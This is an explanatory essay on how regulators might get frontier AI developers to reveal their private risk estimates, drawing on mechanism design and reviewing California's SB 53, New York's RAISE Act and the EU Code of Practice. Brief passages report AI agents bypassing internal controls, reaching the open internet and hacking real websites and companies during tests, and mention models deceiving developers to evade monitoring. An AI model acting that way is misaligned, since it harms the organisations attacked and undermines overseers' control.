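# How regulators can get frontier AI developers to reveal their own estimates of model risk

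## What a developer knows about its model's risk and why it may misreport it

Frontier AI developers are the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Such a model might do harm, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon, and a government that wants to limit that harm has to decide whether the developer may release the model and on what terms. The developer has most of the evidence for that decision, since its staff built and tested the model and often worked with it before anyone outside had seen it. But the developer also earns money from releasing the model, which gives it a reason to understate the risk to the regulator.

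Economists faced the same problem long before AI, in the regulation of utilities, banks and insurers. A regulator needs a fact that only the firm knows, and the firm gains or loses depending on how the regulator uses it. In mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies such situations, theorists look for rules under which a self-interested firm does best by revealing the fact. AI adds a further difficulty because the fact is a probability. A utility's costs are already in its books, but someone may have to work out the probability of a disaster before the developer can reveal it.

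### The private estimate, and whose it is

A developer's *private estimate* is the probability of serious harm that it assigns to a model and that outsiders cannot observe. In principle, this estimate is a number. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a safety argument in which a developer must show that the yearly chance of an event killing 1,000 or more people is below one in ten million.

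Published estimates are vaguer. Anthropic described the risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6 sabotaging the organisations that use it as "very low but not negligible". In August 2026 the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings (roughly, a model acting against its makers' intentions where much depends on what it does) from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell whether such words mean a probability of 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000.

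Few people dispute that developers know more than regulators. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating frontier AI, describes regulators as short of expertise and access to information, with much of the expertise still in private industry. Developers also deliberately withhold some information. Anthropic (2025) published a pilot risk report with some passages redacted, though its technical staff could read them, as could METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Outsiders may not even know that a model exists. Axios reported, for example, that Anthropic's staff heavily use an unreleased "Model 2", which the company has no plans to sell.

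It is less clear who inside the company holds the estimate. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development as very low. The model was too capable for most of the company's autonomy tests to be informative, so the judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", meaning below 50 percent. Five of the 16 at first chose something else. Anthropic followed up with those five by direct message, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five never answered the question, and in an earlier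 version of its review METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

Nothing in this suggests that anyone lied. METR saw no reason to think that the messages put strong pressure on the five, though it had only summaries. It objected that following up only the worrying answers can bias a survey towards reassuring results, and that an answer option covering 0 to 50 percent cannot support a finding of "very low". An employee who put the chance at 1 percent would have chosen the same option as one who put it at 10 percent. METR suggested adding an option below 1 percent or letting people write in any figure.

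NASA shows how far staff and management can drift apart. Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, wrote up what he had learned as a member of the commission on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at about 1 in 100 per flight. Management put it at 1 in 100,000. For the main engines he collected four figures:

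| Who gave the estimate | Chance of engine failure per mission |
| --- | --- |
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The Marshall engineers reported to managers whose figure was over 300 times lower than theirs. A regulator who had asked NASA for its estimate would presumably have received management's figure, the last line of the table. Most theory treats the firm as one decision-maker with one belief. This is acceptable for analyzing incentives, which depend on the belief of whoever decides on the release, but the best-informed person at the firm may be someone else.

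### An honest estimate can still be wrong

Feynman wrote that NASA's officials had "fooled themselves" about the risk; he did not claim that they were knowingly lying. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded one of the booster rockets' rubber seals to a depth of one third of its radius. Experiments had shown that a seal failed only when the cut was a full radius deep, so officials spoke of a "safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the designers had allowed for no erosion, so any erosion was a sign of something nobody understood. Rewarding the officials for candour would have produced the same low estimate of risk, because they believed it.

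AI developers have had similar surprises. Anthropic runs classifiers, filters meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on part of its traffic, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). According to a commentary on the blog ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had not noticed the gap, and when it did, it raised its rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, though no higher than "low". A regulator who had obtained Anthropic's sincere estimate during those eleven months would have received a figure that wrongly assumed the filters were running on all traffic.

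The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points to another case from Anthropic's August report in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). In one evaluation, the model had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and in three incidents it hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

Even people who have all the facts may be poor at turning them into probabilities. After running trials on how AI tools change programmers' productivity, METR was sceptical that employees give calibrated answers about such effects (a forecaster is calibrated if the events they give a 10 percent chance happen about one time in ten). According to Axios, Anthropic wrote in August that it was less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability.

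METR agreed with Anthropic's "very low" risk estimate for automated research, but wrote that it would likely have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It was reassured by its own tests and by months of public use in which nobody credibly reported the feared automation. METR (2026), a review of the sabotage report on the same model, also drew some of its confidence from weeks of deployment without a major incident. A regulator who has to decide before release has no such record.

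### Hidden information, hidden action and disagreement

*Hidden information* is something the developer knows and the regulator does not, such as the private estimate. *Hidden action* is something the developer does, or leaves undone, where the regulator cannot see it: how many hours its testers spend attacking a safeguard, or whether they test at all. A regulator facing hidden information wants a scheme that makes honesty pay, and a regulator facing hidden action wants one that makes effort pay. In AI the two problems run together, because an estimate is the product of effort. A developer that has barely tested its model can report with perfect honesty that it knows of no serious danger. (The idle filters at Anthropic fit neither description. The company had no knowledge to hide, and on the published accounts it did not choose to switch them off.)

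A developer's risk estimate can also differ from the regulator's when the developer has no better evidence. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) presents an economic model of this possibility. Developers in the model are more optimistic than society about the harm an algorithm will do, and their optimism is "dogmatic", meaning that it does not come from information the regulator lacks. The paper cites the field's pioneers as evidence that such disagreement is real. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun are both well informed, but Hinton resigned from Google to speak openly about the dangers of AI, while LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, has dismissed them as overblown.

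How useful an honest report is depends on what the developer's estimate is based on. If a developer says 1 percent because of test results that the regulator has not seen, the regulator should move towards 1 percent. If it says 1 percent because its leaders are optimists, the regulator has learned about the company but not about the model. Real estimates surely reflect both private evidence and temperament, and the developer itself may not know how much each contributes.

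### A running example

Suppose a developer has finished a model. Releasing it would earn the developer $1bn, and an accident would cost the public $20bn. The developer privately estimates the chance of an accident at either 1 percent or 10 percent. Assume for now that this estimate is sound and based on evidence only the developer has. Economists call such private information the developer's *type*, so here the low type has an estimate of 1 percent and the high type 10 percent. The regulator knows all these figures but not which type it faces. From past experience, it puts the chance that the developer is the low type at 60 percent.

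| | Low type | High type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private estimate of an accident | 1% | 10% |
| Regulator's probability of facing this type | 60% | 40% |
| Developer's gain from release | $1bn | $1bn |
| Expected harm to the public | $0.2bn | $2bn |
| Social value of release | +$0.8bn | −$1bn |

Social value here is the developer's gain minus the expected harm, and it reaches zero at an accident probability of 5 percent. This is a case of *one-sided private information*, in which only the developer knows something relevant that the other party does not. In practice, both sides can have private information, since a government's intelligence service may know things about would-be attackers that no developer knows.

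Without further information, a regulator faces an average risk of 4.6 percent (0.6 × 1 plus 0.4 × 10), just under the 5 percent line. It therefore does best to let both types release, for an expected value of 0.6 × $0.8bn − 0.4 × $1bn = $0.08bn. If it could tell the types apart, it would let only the low type release, for an expected value of 0.6 × $0.8bn = $0.48bn. Knowing the type is therefore worth $0.40bn, the most the regulator should spend to learn it.

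That figure depends on the estimate being sound. If the two types differed only in temperament, the risk would be 4.6 percent for both, and learning the type would be worth nothing to the regulator.

### Which way the lie goes

The simplest scheme is for the regulator to ask developers for their risk estimates and approve any model with a reported risk below 5 percent. If both types answered truthfully, the public would get the full $0.48bn. But the high type earns nothing by reporting 10 percent and $1bn by reporting 1 percent, so it reports 1 percent, as the low type does. The regulator therefore approves everyone, and the public again gets only $0.08bn. Economists call this *pooling*, when all types act alike and their behaviour reveals nothing. The opposite is *separating*, when their choices differ and reveal each developer's type.

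Whether a developer gains by understating or overstating its model's risk depends on how the regulator uses the report. Guerreiro and colleagues describe a tax on which developers would "feign pessimism", because the regulator charges less to a firm that already fears its own product. A cruder tax, equal to the harm the developer itself predicts, would encourage understatement. A high-risk developer would owe $2bn if it told the truth and $0.2bn if it reported a 1 percent risk. Before a regulator can correct for bias in the reports, it has to work out whether its own rule encourages developers to overstate or understate risk.

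A developer can also avoid forming an estimate. Suppose it is unwilling to lie, out of principle or fear of prosecution, and has not yet investigated its model. Its honest belief is then 4.6 percent, the same as the regulator's. If it reports that figure, it gets approval and earns $1bn. If it investigates first and reports what it finds, it has a 40 percent chance of discovering that it is the high type and losing the release, so its expected gain falls by $0.4bn to $0.6bn, even if the investigation is free. A ban on lying without a duty to investigate therefore gives the developer a financial incentive not to investigate. The incentive is stronger if a written estimate could become evidence in court.

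### Charging the developer for accidents

The regulator may not need to ask developers for their estimates. Suppose the law lets anyone release a model but makes the developer pay *F* if an accident follows. A developer with private estimate *p* expects to earn $1bn − *pF* from release and goes ahead if that is above zero. The low type releases if *F* is below $100bn, and the high type releases only if *F* is below $10bn. Any *F* between $10bn and $100bn therefore separates the two types, because only the low type releases, and the public gets $0.48bn.

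The band is so wide because the example has only two types. If private estimates could fall anywhere between 0 and 100 percent, only a charge of *F* = $20bn, the full cost of the accident, would put the dividing line at exactly 5 percent. At that charge, the developer weighs the same sums as the public does.

This fails when the developer cannot pay. *Limited liability* means that a developer cannot pay more than it owns, however large the harm. Suppose a high type has only $8bn to lose. However high *F* is set, the developer expects to pay at most 10 percent of $8bn, or $0.8bn. It gains $1bn from releasing the model, so it releases. The low type also releases, so the types pool again. In this example, liability sorts developers only if they have more than $10bn to lose, so it fails for thinly funded firms. Guerreiro and colleagues assume a tighter limit, under which the charge in any period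 cannot exceed that period's sales revenue. They find that charges after the fact then fail even when the developer and regulator agree about the risk.

Another weakness they mention is that harm may be hard to measure or to trace to a particular model. If courts could trace an accident to its source only one time in four, the developer would expect to pay only a quarter of the bill, and *F* would have to exceed $40bn to deter the high type.

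The effect of liability also depends on what the developer believes, even if that belief is wrong. A developer that sincerely puts the risk at 1 percent when the evidence supports 10 percent expects to pay $0.2bn under a $20bn charge, so it releases the model. The regulator could stop it only with a charge above $100bn, which would also stop every truly safe model. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore favour after-the-fact charges where developers have much better information and disagreement is limited. They prefer controls before release where the disagreement is over beliefs or developers cannot pay.

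### Charging the developer for inaccuracy

Weather forecasters have long had a way of judging stated probabilities, and it suggests a different remedy. The regulator records the developer's stated probability *q*, waits, and charges it according to how far *q* was from what happened. Under a squared-error rule of size *k*, the charge is *k*(1 − *q*)² if an accident occurs and *kq*² if none does. A developer whose true estimate is *p* expects to pay

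*k*[(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)].

The developer can influence only the first term, which is zero when *q* equals *p*, so it minimizes its expected charge by stating its real estimate. A payment with this property is a *proper scoring rule*.

On its own, the rule makes honesty optimal for any positive *k*, but the report also determines whether the developer may release its model. A developer that believes the risk is 10 percent but reports 1 percent raises its expected charge by *k* × (0.09)² = 0.0081*k* and gains a release worth $1bn. Honesty is therefore the better choice only if *k* exceeds $1bn ÷ 0.0081, or about $123bn. *k* must be this large because the difference between 1 and 10 percent, though important to the public, is small on a scale from 0 to 100, and squaring it makes it smaller still. A logarithmic rule, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, would need a *k* of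 only about $7bn, but a developer that had reported 1 percent would still owe about $32bn after an accident.

Few developers could pay such sums, and the squared-error rule rewards one that cannot for understating its risk. Take again a high type with $8bn to lose, and let *k* be $123bn. After an accident, it loses its $8bn whatever it reported. If no accident happens, it owes $1.23bn for truthfully reporting a 10 percent risk, but only about $0.01bn for reporting 1 percent. Its expected charge is about $1.9bn if it tells the truth and $0.8bn if it lies, so it would understate the risk even if no release depended on its report.

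The calculation also makes the strong assumption that the regulator will have an outcome to score whether or not it approves the release. A model that stays off the market cannot cause the accident in question, so if a developer reports 10 percent and the regulator refuses the release, there is no outcome to compare with the forecast. The regulator could score something that happens either way, such as the result of a later test, if the test is a good enough stand-in for the accident. Or it could score only the models it approves. A developer that reported 1 percent would then pay 98 percent of *k* after an accident and next to nothing otherwise. This amounts to liability for the accident, and it separates the types for any *k* between roughly $10bn and $101bn.

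### What any scheme has to satisfy

A regulator might try many other schemes, such as questionnaires, hearings, staged negotiations or licences with conditions. Theorists avoid checking each one by using the *revelation principle*, which *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) credits to Allan Gibbard and Roger Myerson in the 1970s. If any kind of scheme produces a certain outcome for each type when every developer acts in its own interest, a direct scheme can produce the same outcome. In a direct scheme, the regulator asks each developer for its type, and each developer does best by answering truthfully.

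The $20bn liability charge can be translated this way. Developers report nothing under it, but the regulator could get the same result by asking for their risk estimates. A developer that reports 1 percent may release and owes $20bn if there is an accident, while one that reports 10 percent may not release and owes nothing. On average, the low type gets $0.8bn by telling the truth and nothing by lying, while the high type gets nothing by telling the truth and loses $1bn by lying. Both do best by reporting honestly, which makes the rule *incentive compatible*. The 5 percent approval rule is not, because the high type gains $1bn by lying.

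The revelation principle is most useful for showing what cannot work. Suppose the regulator can only approve or refuse a model, and has no fines, payments or evidence of its own. The principle lets us consider only direct schemes, in which each possible report leads to some chance of approval. Approval is worth $1bn to both types of developer, so both will make whichever report has the better chance. Both will report truthfully only if the two chances are equal, and then the report doesn't affect the decision. No questionnaire or hearing can therefore get this regulator above $0.08bn.

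To keep developers in, a voluntary scheme must also meet the *participation constraint*, the condition that a developer is no worse off inside the scheme than outside it. The choice to participate is central to Singh and colleagues' theory, in which the regulator sets licence terms so that a developer with a non-compliant model expects to lose money by entering the market and stays out, while a compliant one expects a profit and enters.

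Whether the constraint holds depends on what a developer can do if it doesn't take part. Under the $20bn charge the low type expects $0.8bn, so it joins if staying out means not releasing. If it can stay out and release with no charge, it gets $1bn, and both types stay out. The squared-error rule with a *k* of $123bn fails even when staying out means not releasing. An honest low type expects to pay 0.0099*k*, about $1.2bn, for a release worth $1bn, so it stays out, and the public loses a model it would have wanted. The regulator could bring it back with a fixed payment of about $0.2bn, which doesn't change the incentive to be honest. But to keep an honest high type from losing by taking part, the payment would have to be about $11bn. The regulator would have to pay this to every developer that reports, because it can't tell the types apart, and the information is worth only $0.40bn.

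## Laws that require developers to report their risk assessments

Governments can require developers to report their risk assessments. California was the first American state to do so. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. New York has since passed a close copy, and the European Union has its own rules. These laws produce a good deal of information about how developers test their models. They are less effective at getting developers to reveal their private risk estimates, partly because only the European rules involve a probability of harm.

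### What California requires

SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, meaning those whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500m in the previous year.

A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework must include the thresholds at which the developer would consider a model's capabilities dangerous, the safeguards it would apply and its use of outside assessors. With each new model, the developer also publishes a transparency report summarising its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. The developer may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full text for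 five years.

Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. They do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they specify. A rule that applied only to released models would not cover this risk. For example, Anthropic would not need to publish a transparency report for its unreleased "Model 2" as long as it kept the model in-house, but it would have to include any assessment of catastrophic risk from the model's internal use in its summary.

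SB 53 requires developers to summarise any risk assessments they make, but their obligation to make them comes through a framework they write themselves. A developer with an undemanding framework can follow it fully and still have little to report. SB 53 therefore leaves developers with some incentive not to investigate risks, though a weaker one than they would have under a law that only banned lying.

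Developers must also tell the office about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts someone's life in imminent danger, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control over a model count only if they lead to death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour and the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

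A September 2026 explainer by CNA describes two incidents from that year. OpenAI's agents bypassed internal controls, reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, and Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies during security tests. CNA mentions no deaths or injuries in either case, so it is not obvious that either incident fits the definition in SB 53 and had to be reported to California. There is also no general federal duty to report. CNA concludes that a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to disclose it unless there is also a data breach, an effect on investors, harm to consumers or a sector-specific rule.

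SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that are reasonable and in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1m per violation. In the running example, the high type gained $1bn by passing for the low type, a thousand times that maximum. Developers have less to gain from lying under SB 53, because no release depends on the report. A developer that admits to a 10 percent risk may still release its model. It could lose customers, alarm investors and provoke stricter laws, but these harms are smaller and less certain than losing the release.

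The law also lets staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents go to the attorney general if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. The developer may not retaliate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel. At NASA, such a channel might have let engineers report their much higher estimate to somebody outside. An employee at an AI company who puts the risk at 10 percent when the published report implies 1 percent would still have to decide whether a difference of opinion amounts to a specific and substantial danger.

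### The first year

When the law took effect, California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) had yet to release its reporting system and was relying on interim contact details, according to Mondaq's guide for company lawyers, *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Developers can now file incident reports and risk summaries confidentially through an online portal, described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Members of the public can also use the portal to report incidents.

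Outsiders do not know what developers have submitted to the office. Its annual reports begin in January 2027 and will give only anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. SB 53 does not require those reports to cover the quarterly risk summaries, and it exempts the summaries from the state's public records law. People outside government may never be able to compare what a developer told California with what it told its customers.

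The fullest look back so far comes from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, support the law's basic bargain, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check their claims. But their report is largely a guide to decisions that California still has to take, such as which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They also write that the state will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches it. After a year, then, the trusting is in place and the verifying is still under construction. (The report's contributors are close to their subject. Since working on it, one has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI and a third the Office of Emergency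 Services.)

### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally quite different from California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul approved it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the March 2026 amendment aligned it with the California law, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

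Most of the amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, matches SB 53 clause for clause, including the exception for good faith. The penalty rises to $3m for repeat violations. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports. A developer needs the office's agreement to submit its internal-use summaries on any schedule other than every three months, while in California it only has to communicate the schedule it chooses. The New York act has no counterpart to California's chapter on whistleblowers.

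New York is also stricter about delay. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from when it "discovers" an incident, but according to Mondaq the statute doesn't define that word, so each company must decide when the 15 days begin. New York gives a developer 72 hours from when it knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. Such deadlines are meant to prevent delays like OpenAI's late notice to Australia of the breach of a Medicare portal, though a report to an office in California or New York would not by itself have informed the Australian government.

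The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate the models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. Before placing a model on the market, signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on its risks and safeguards, as the law firm BCLP explains in *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

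The AI Office has stronger powers than its American counterparts. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). The AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. Staffing may limit the Office more than its legal powers do. When the Code came out in 2025, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter wrote that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following developments at the frontier, and they urged the Commission to expand the AI safety unit to 100 people.

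### Probability, severity or description

Neither American law requires a developer to state a probability. Both define catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn of damage, in a single incident. This definition sets a numerical threshold for severity but not for likelihood. Developers must summarise the results of their assessments, but if those results are expressed in words, the summary can be too. New York's office may have some room to require more, because it can prescribe the contents of the disclosure statement that large developers file every two years. The act itself lists only names, addresses, owners and contacts for that statement.

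The Code of Practice comes closer. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories set tiers of systemic risk and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimates may be time ranges or probability distributions, and signatories must justify them and state the underlying assumptions. These estimates cover when a danger will arrive, not how likely it is to do harm. Under Measure 3.4, signatories also estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but they may express the result as a percentage range or as a word such as "moderate".

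| | California | New York | EU Code of Practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of harm | Not required | Not required | Required, in numbers or words |
| Severity of harm | Fixed by the legal definition | Fixed by the legal definition | Developer estimates it |
| Forecast | Not required | Not required | When a model will exceed the highest risk tier reached so far |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days (critical infrastructure) or 5 days (cybersecurity breach) |
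| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m | 3% of turnover or €15m, under the AI Act |

So a developer can satisfy all three regimes without ever writing down a figure such as 1 percent or 10 percent.

### What a verbal rating reveals

Anthropic publishes more than most laws would require. It releases each new model with a system card, a long document on how the company tested the model. It also publishes separate risk reports. In 2026, Anthropic rated the overall alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 "very low" and the misalignment risk of Claude Opus 5.5 "low".

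If the company used the same scale both times, the two ratings show that it considered the later model riskier, but not by how much. A rise in estimated risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000 might move a model from "very low" to "low", and so might a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20. The ratings also don't show the reason for the change. A company might raise its rating because it has found evidence of danger, or because its tests have become less informative, as Anthropic's had by August, and it can no longer rule a danger out.

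Intelligence agencies have faced the same problem. *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), by Sherman Kent, who oversaw the CIA's estimates, recounts how his staff warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia in 1951. When Kent later asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. His remedy was a table that matched each phrase to a range of percentages. With such a table, words would be good enough for many purposes. If a regulator knew that "very low" meant below 2 percent and "low" meant 2 to 15 percent, it could tell from honest ratings which type it faced in the running example.

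A rating also depends on choices that rarely appear in a summary. Martino Lena gives an example from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, so a refusal in a capability test did not show whether the model could do the task. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, which errs on the side of overstating the danger, and disclosed this choice. Another developer might count refusals as failures and give an identical model a lower rating. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to publish its own list of such choices, so that providers have to state each one as a choice.

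A common scale and a list of choices would make the reports easier to read, but two bodies of theory lead to opposite conclusions about whether developers would fill them in truthfully.

### When silence is bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers of 1981, explained why a firm might reveal unfavourable facts without a law requiring it. Suppose four developers have private risk estimates of 1, 4, 7 and 10 percent. Each can prove its figure or stay silent, but can't fake a proof, and each wants to look as safe as possible. If all four stay silent, outsiders assume the average, 5.5 percent. The developers at 1 and 4 percent would look better if they proved their figures, so they do. Outsiders then assume that the silent developers average 8.5 percent, so the developer at 7 percent proves its figure too. Only the developer at 10 percent is still silent, and outsiders can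 infer its estimate from that. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

Unravelling, in which safe developers disclose voluntarily and the regulator suspects the rest, depends on proof, and a developer can prove only some of what goes into its risk estimate. It can let an outsider rerun a test and confirm that the model failed to design a pathogen, but it can't prove that it believes the chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent, because that figure also depends on judgements about attackers, safeguards and whatever the tests missed. Unravelling may therefore lead developers to reveal test results, and readers should be suspicious of a system card that leaves out a standard test. If it could also make developers reveal their estimates, a regulator would hardly need SB 53.

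Outsiders must also know that the developer has something to reveal. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that a firm with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for a firm with no news. Suppose that in the running example low types can prove their 1 percent risk, and that some developers have not investigated and can't prove that they haven't. When a developer stays silent, the regulator can't tell whether it is a high type, at 10 percent, or one that never investigated, at 4.6 percent. If most developers have investigated, the average risk among silent developers is above the 5 percent line and the regulator refuses release. Once more than five in six have not investigated, the average falls below the line and the regulator lets the high type release its model. A duty to investigate therefore makes silence more informative even if the regulator never sees the findings, which is a reason to regret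 that SB 53 leaves so much of that duty to the developer's own framework.

Legitimate reasons for secrecy also make it harder to infer that a developer is withholding bad results. SB 53 lets developers redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. Instructions for defeating a safeguard should not be public, but a reader can't tell whether a redacted passage contains such instructions or a bad result.

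People also tend to be too trusting. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested unravelling in a laboratory experiment where senders could either disclose a number truthfully or withhold it. Receivers were not suspicious enough of senders who withheld their numbers, and senders with poor numbers took advantage of this by withholding them. The subjects played for small sums, and a specialist regulator should be more suspicious, but customers and legislators might not be.

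### Cheap talk

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) studies what economists call *cheap talk*, where nobody can verify a claim and the speaker loses nothing by making it. The speaker can still convey some information if the two sides' interests don't differ too much, but only in coarse categories.

To apply their model here, suppose an AI system's risk is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 percent, and the developer knows the figure but the regulator doesn't. The regulator wants safeguards that match the true risk, while the developer wants safeguards suited to a risk 1 percentage point lower. If the true risk is 6 percent, for example, the developer wants safeguards suited to 5 percent. Each side's loss grows with the square of the difference between the risk level the safeguards are set for and the level it prefers.

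Precise reports can't stay credible here. If the regulator believed them, every developer would understate its estimate by one point, and the regulator would stop believing them. Reports in two broad categories can stay credible, with "low" for anything up to 7 percent and "high" for anything above. The regulator sets safeguards for the middle of the reported range, which is 3.5 percent for "low" and 8.5 percent for "high". A developer at exactly 7 percent would like safeguards for 6 percent, which is 2.5 points from either level, so both reports suit it equally well. Any developer below 7 percent prefers to report "low" and any developer above prefers "high", so the reports are truthful and the regulator can rely on them.

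In general, if the risk ranges over *L* points and the developer wants to be treated as *b* points safer than it is, the largest possible number of categories is the largest whole number *N* for which

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < *L*.

With *L* at 10, a gap of half a point allows three categories. A gap of 2.5 points or more allows only one, so the regulator learns nothing from the report. The 5 percent approval rule in the running example is an extreme case, since both types want approval whatever the risk.

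The reassuring category is also the widest. In the example, "low" covers 7 points and "high" covers 3, because developers are tempted to understate risk and the regulator can believe a "low" rating only if it covers a wide range. Published ratings that cluster at "low" and "very low", without figures, are about what the model predicts. An honest company with fairly safe AI models would publish the same ratings, so the pattern doesn't show that any developer is understating risk.

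Developers can be penalized for false statements under SB 53, but it is hard to show that a probability was false. Suppose that in the running example both types report 1 percent. A high type that lied has a 90 percent chance of having no accident, in which case the lie goes undetected. If the state punished every developer that had an accident, about 13 percent of those punished would be low types that had told the truth. An internal document that puts the risk at 10 percent would be much better evidence of a lie. The ban on false statements is therefore easiest to enforce against developers that write their estimates down.

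### Once an estimate triggers a limit

Other industries use numerical limits on risk, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. An equivalent for AI would be a limit on how much a model may raise the chance of an event such as a successful biological attack.

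They see one advantage in such a limit, which is that it stops a company from deciding that a risk is acceptable once it knows how large the risk is. But they also warn that it may encourage artificially low estimates. A company that can't change the limit can lower its estimate instead. It can do this without lying, because an AI risk estimate involves dozens of assumptions, and a team that wants to release a model can resolve each doubtful one in its own favour. Developers far below the limit would have no reason to do this, so a regulator might look for an unusual number of estimates just below it.

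Reports that are fairly candid today might therefore become less so if a legislature restricted developers based on the risk they report. A Californian developer now loses little by rating its risk "low" rather than "very low". If a "low" rating meant a six-month delay, its staff would have a strong reason to choose "very low" on the same evidence. SB 53 already creates a mild version of this incentive. It requires a developer to follow its own framework, so a developer that promises certain safeguards above a threshold must apply them if its assessment exceeds that threshold. It can avoid this obligation by nudging its assessment down or by writing a vaguer promise.

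Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk limits mainly to help set capability thresholds, such as whether a model can give expert help with a weapon, and base decisions mostly on those thresholds. Capabilities are easier to measure than risk, and outsiders can repeat the measurements. But someone still has to estimate how much risk a given capability brings. A developer might skew that estimate too, although it would have to do so openly and before it knew whether its next model would cross the threshold.

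The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes that third-party assessors estimate the risk instead of the developer. The assessors would judge whether each frontier company stays under a monthly cap on the existential risk it incurs, for example 1 percent. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines when a regulator could keep a promise to enforce such a cap. A cap of 1 percent a month is loose by aviation standards, since a company that stayed at it for a year would run an 11 percent chance of catastrophe. But it is strict compared with the AI Futures Project's own example, in which going at full speed from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk.

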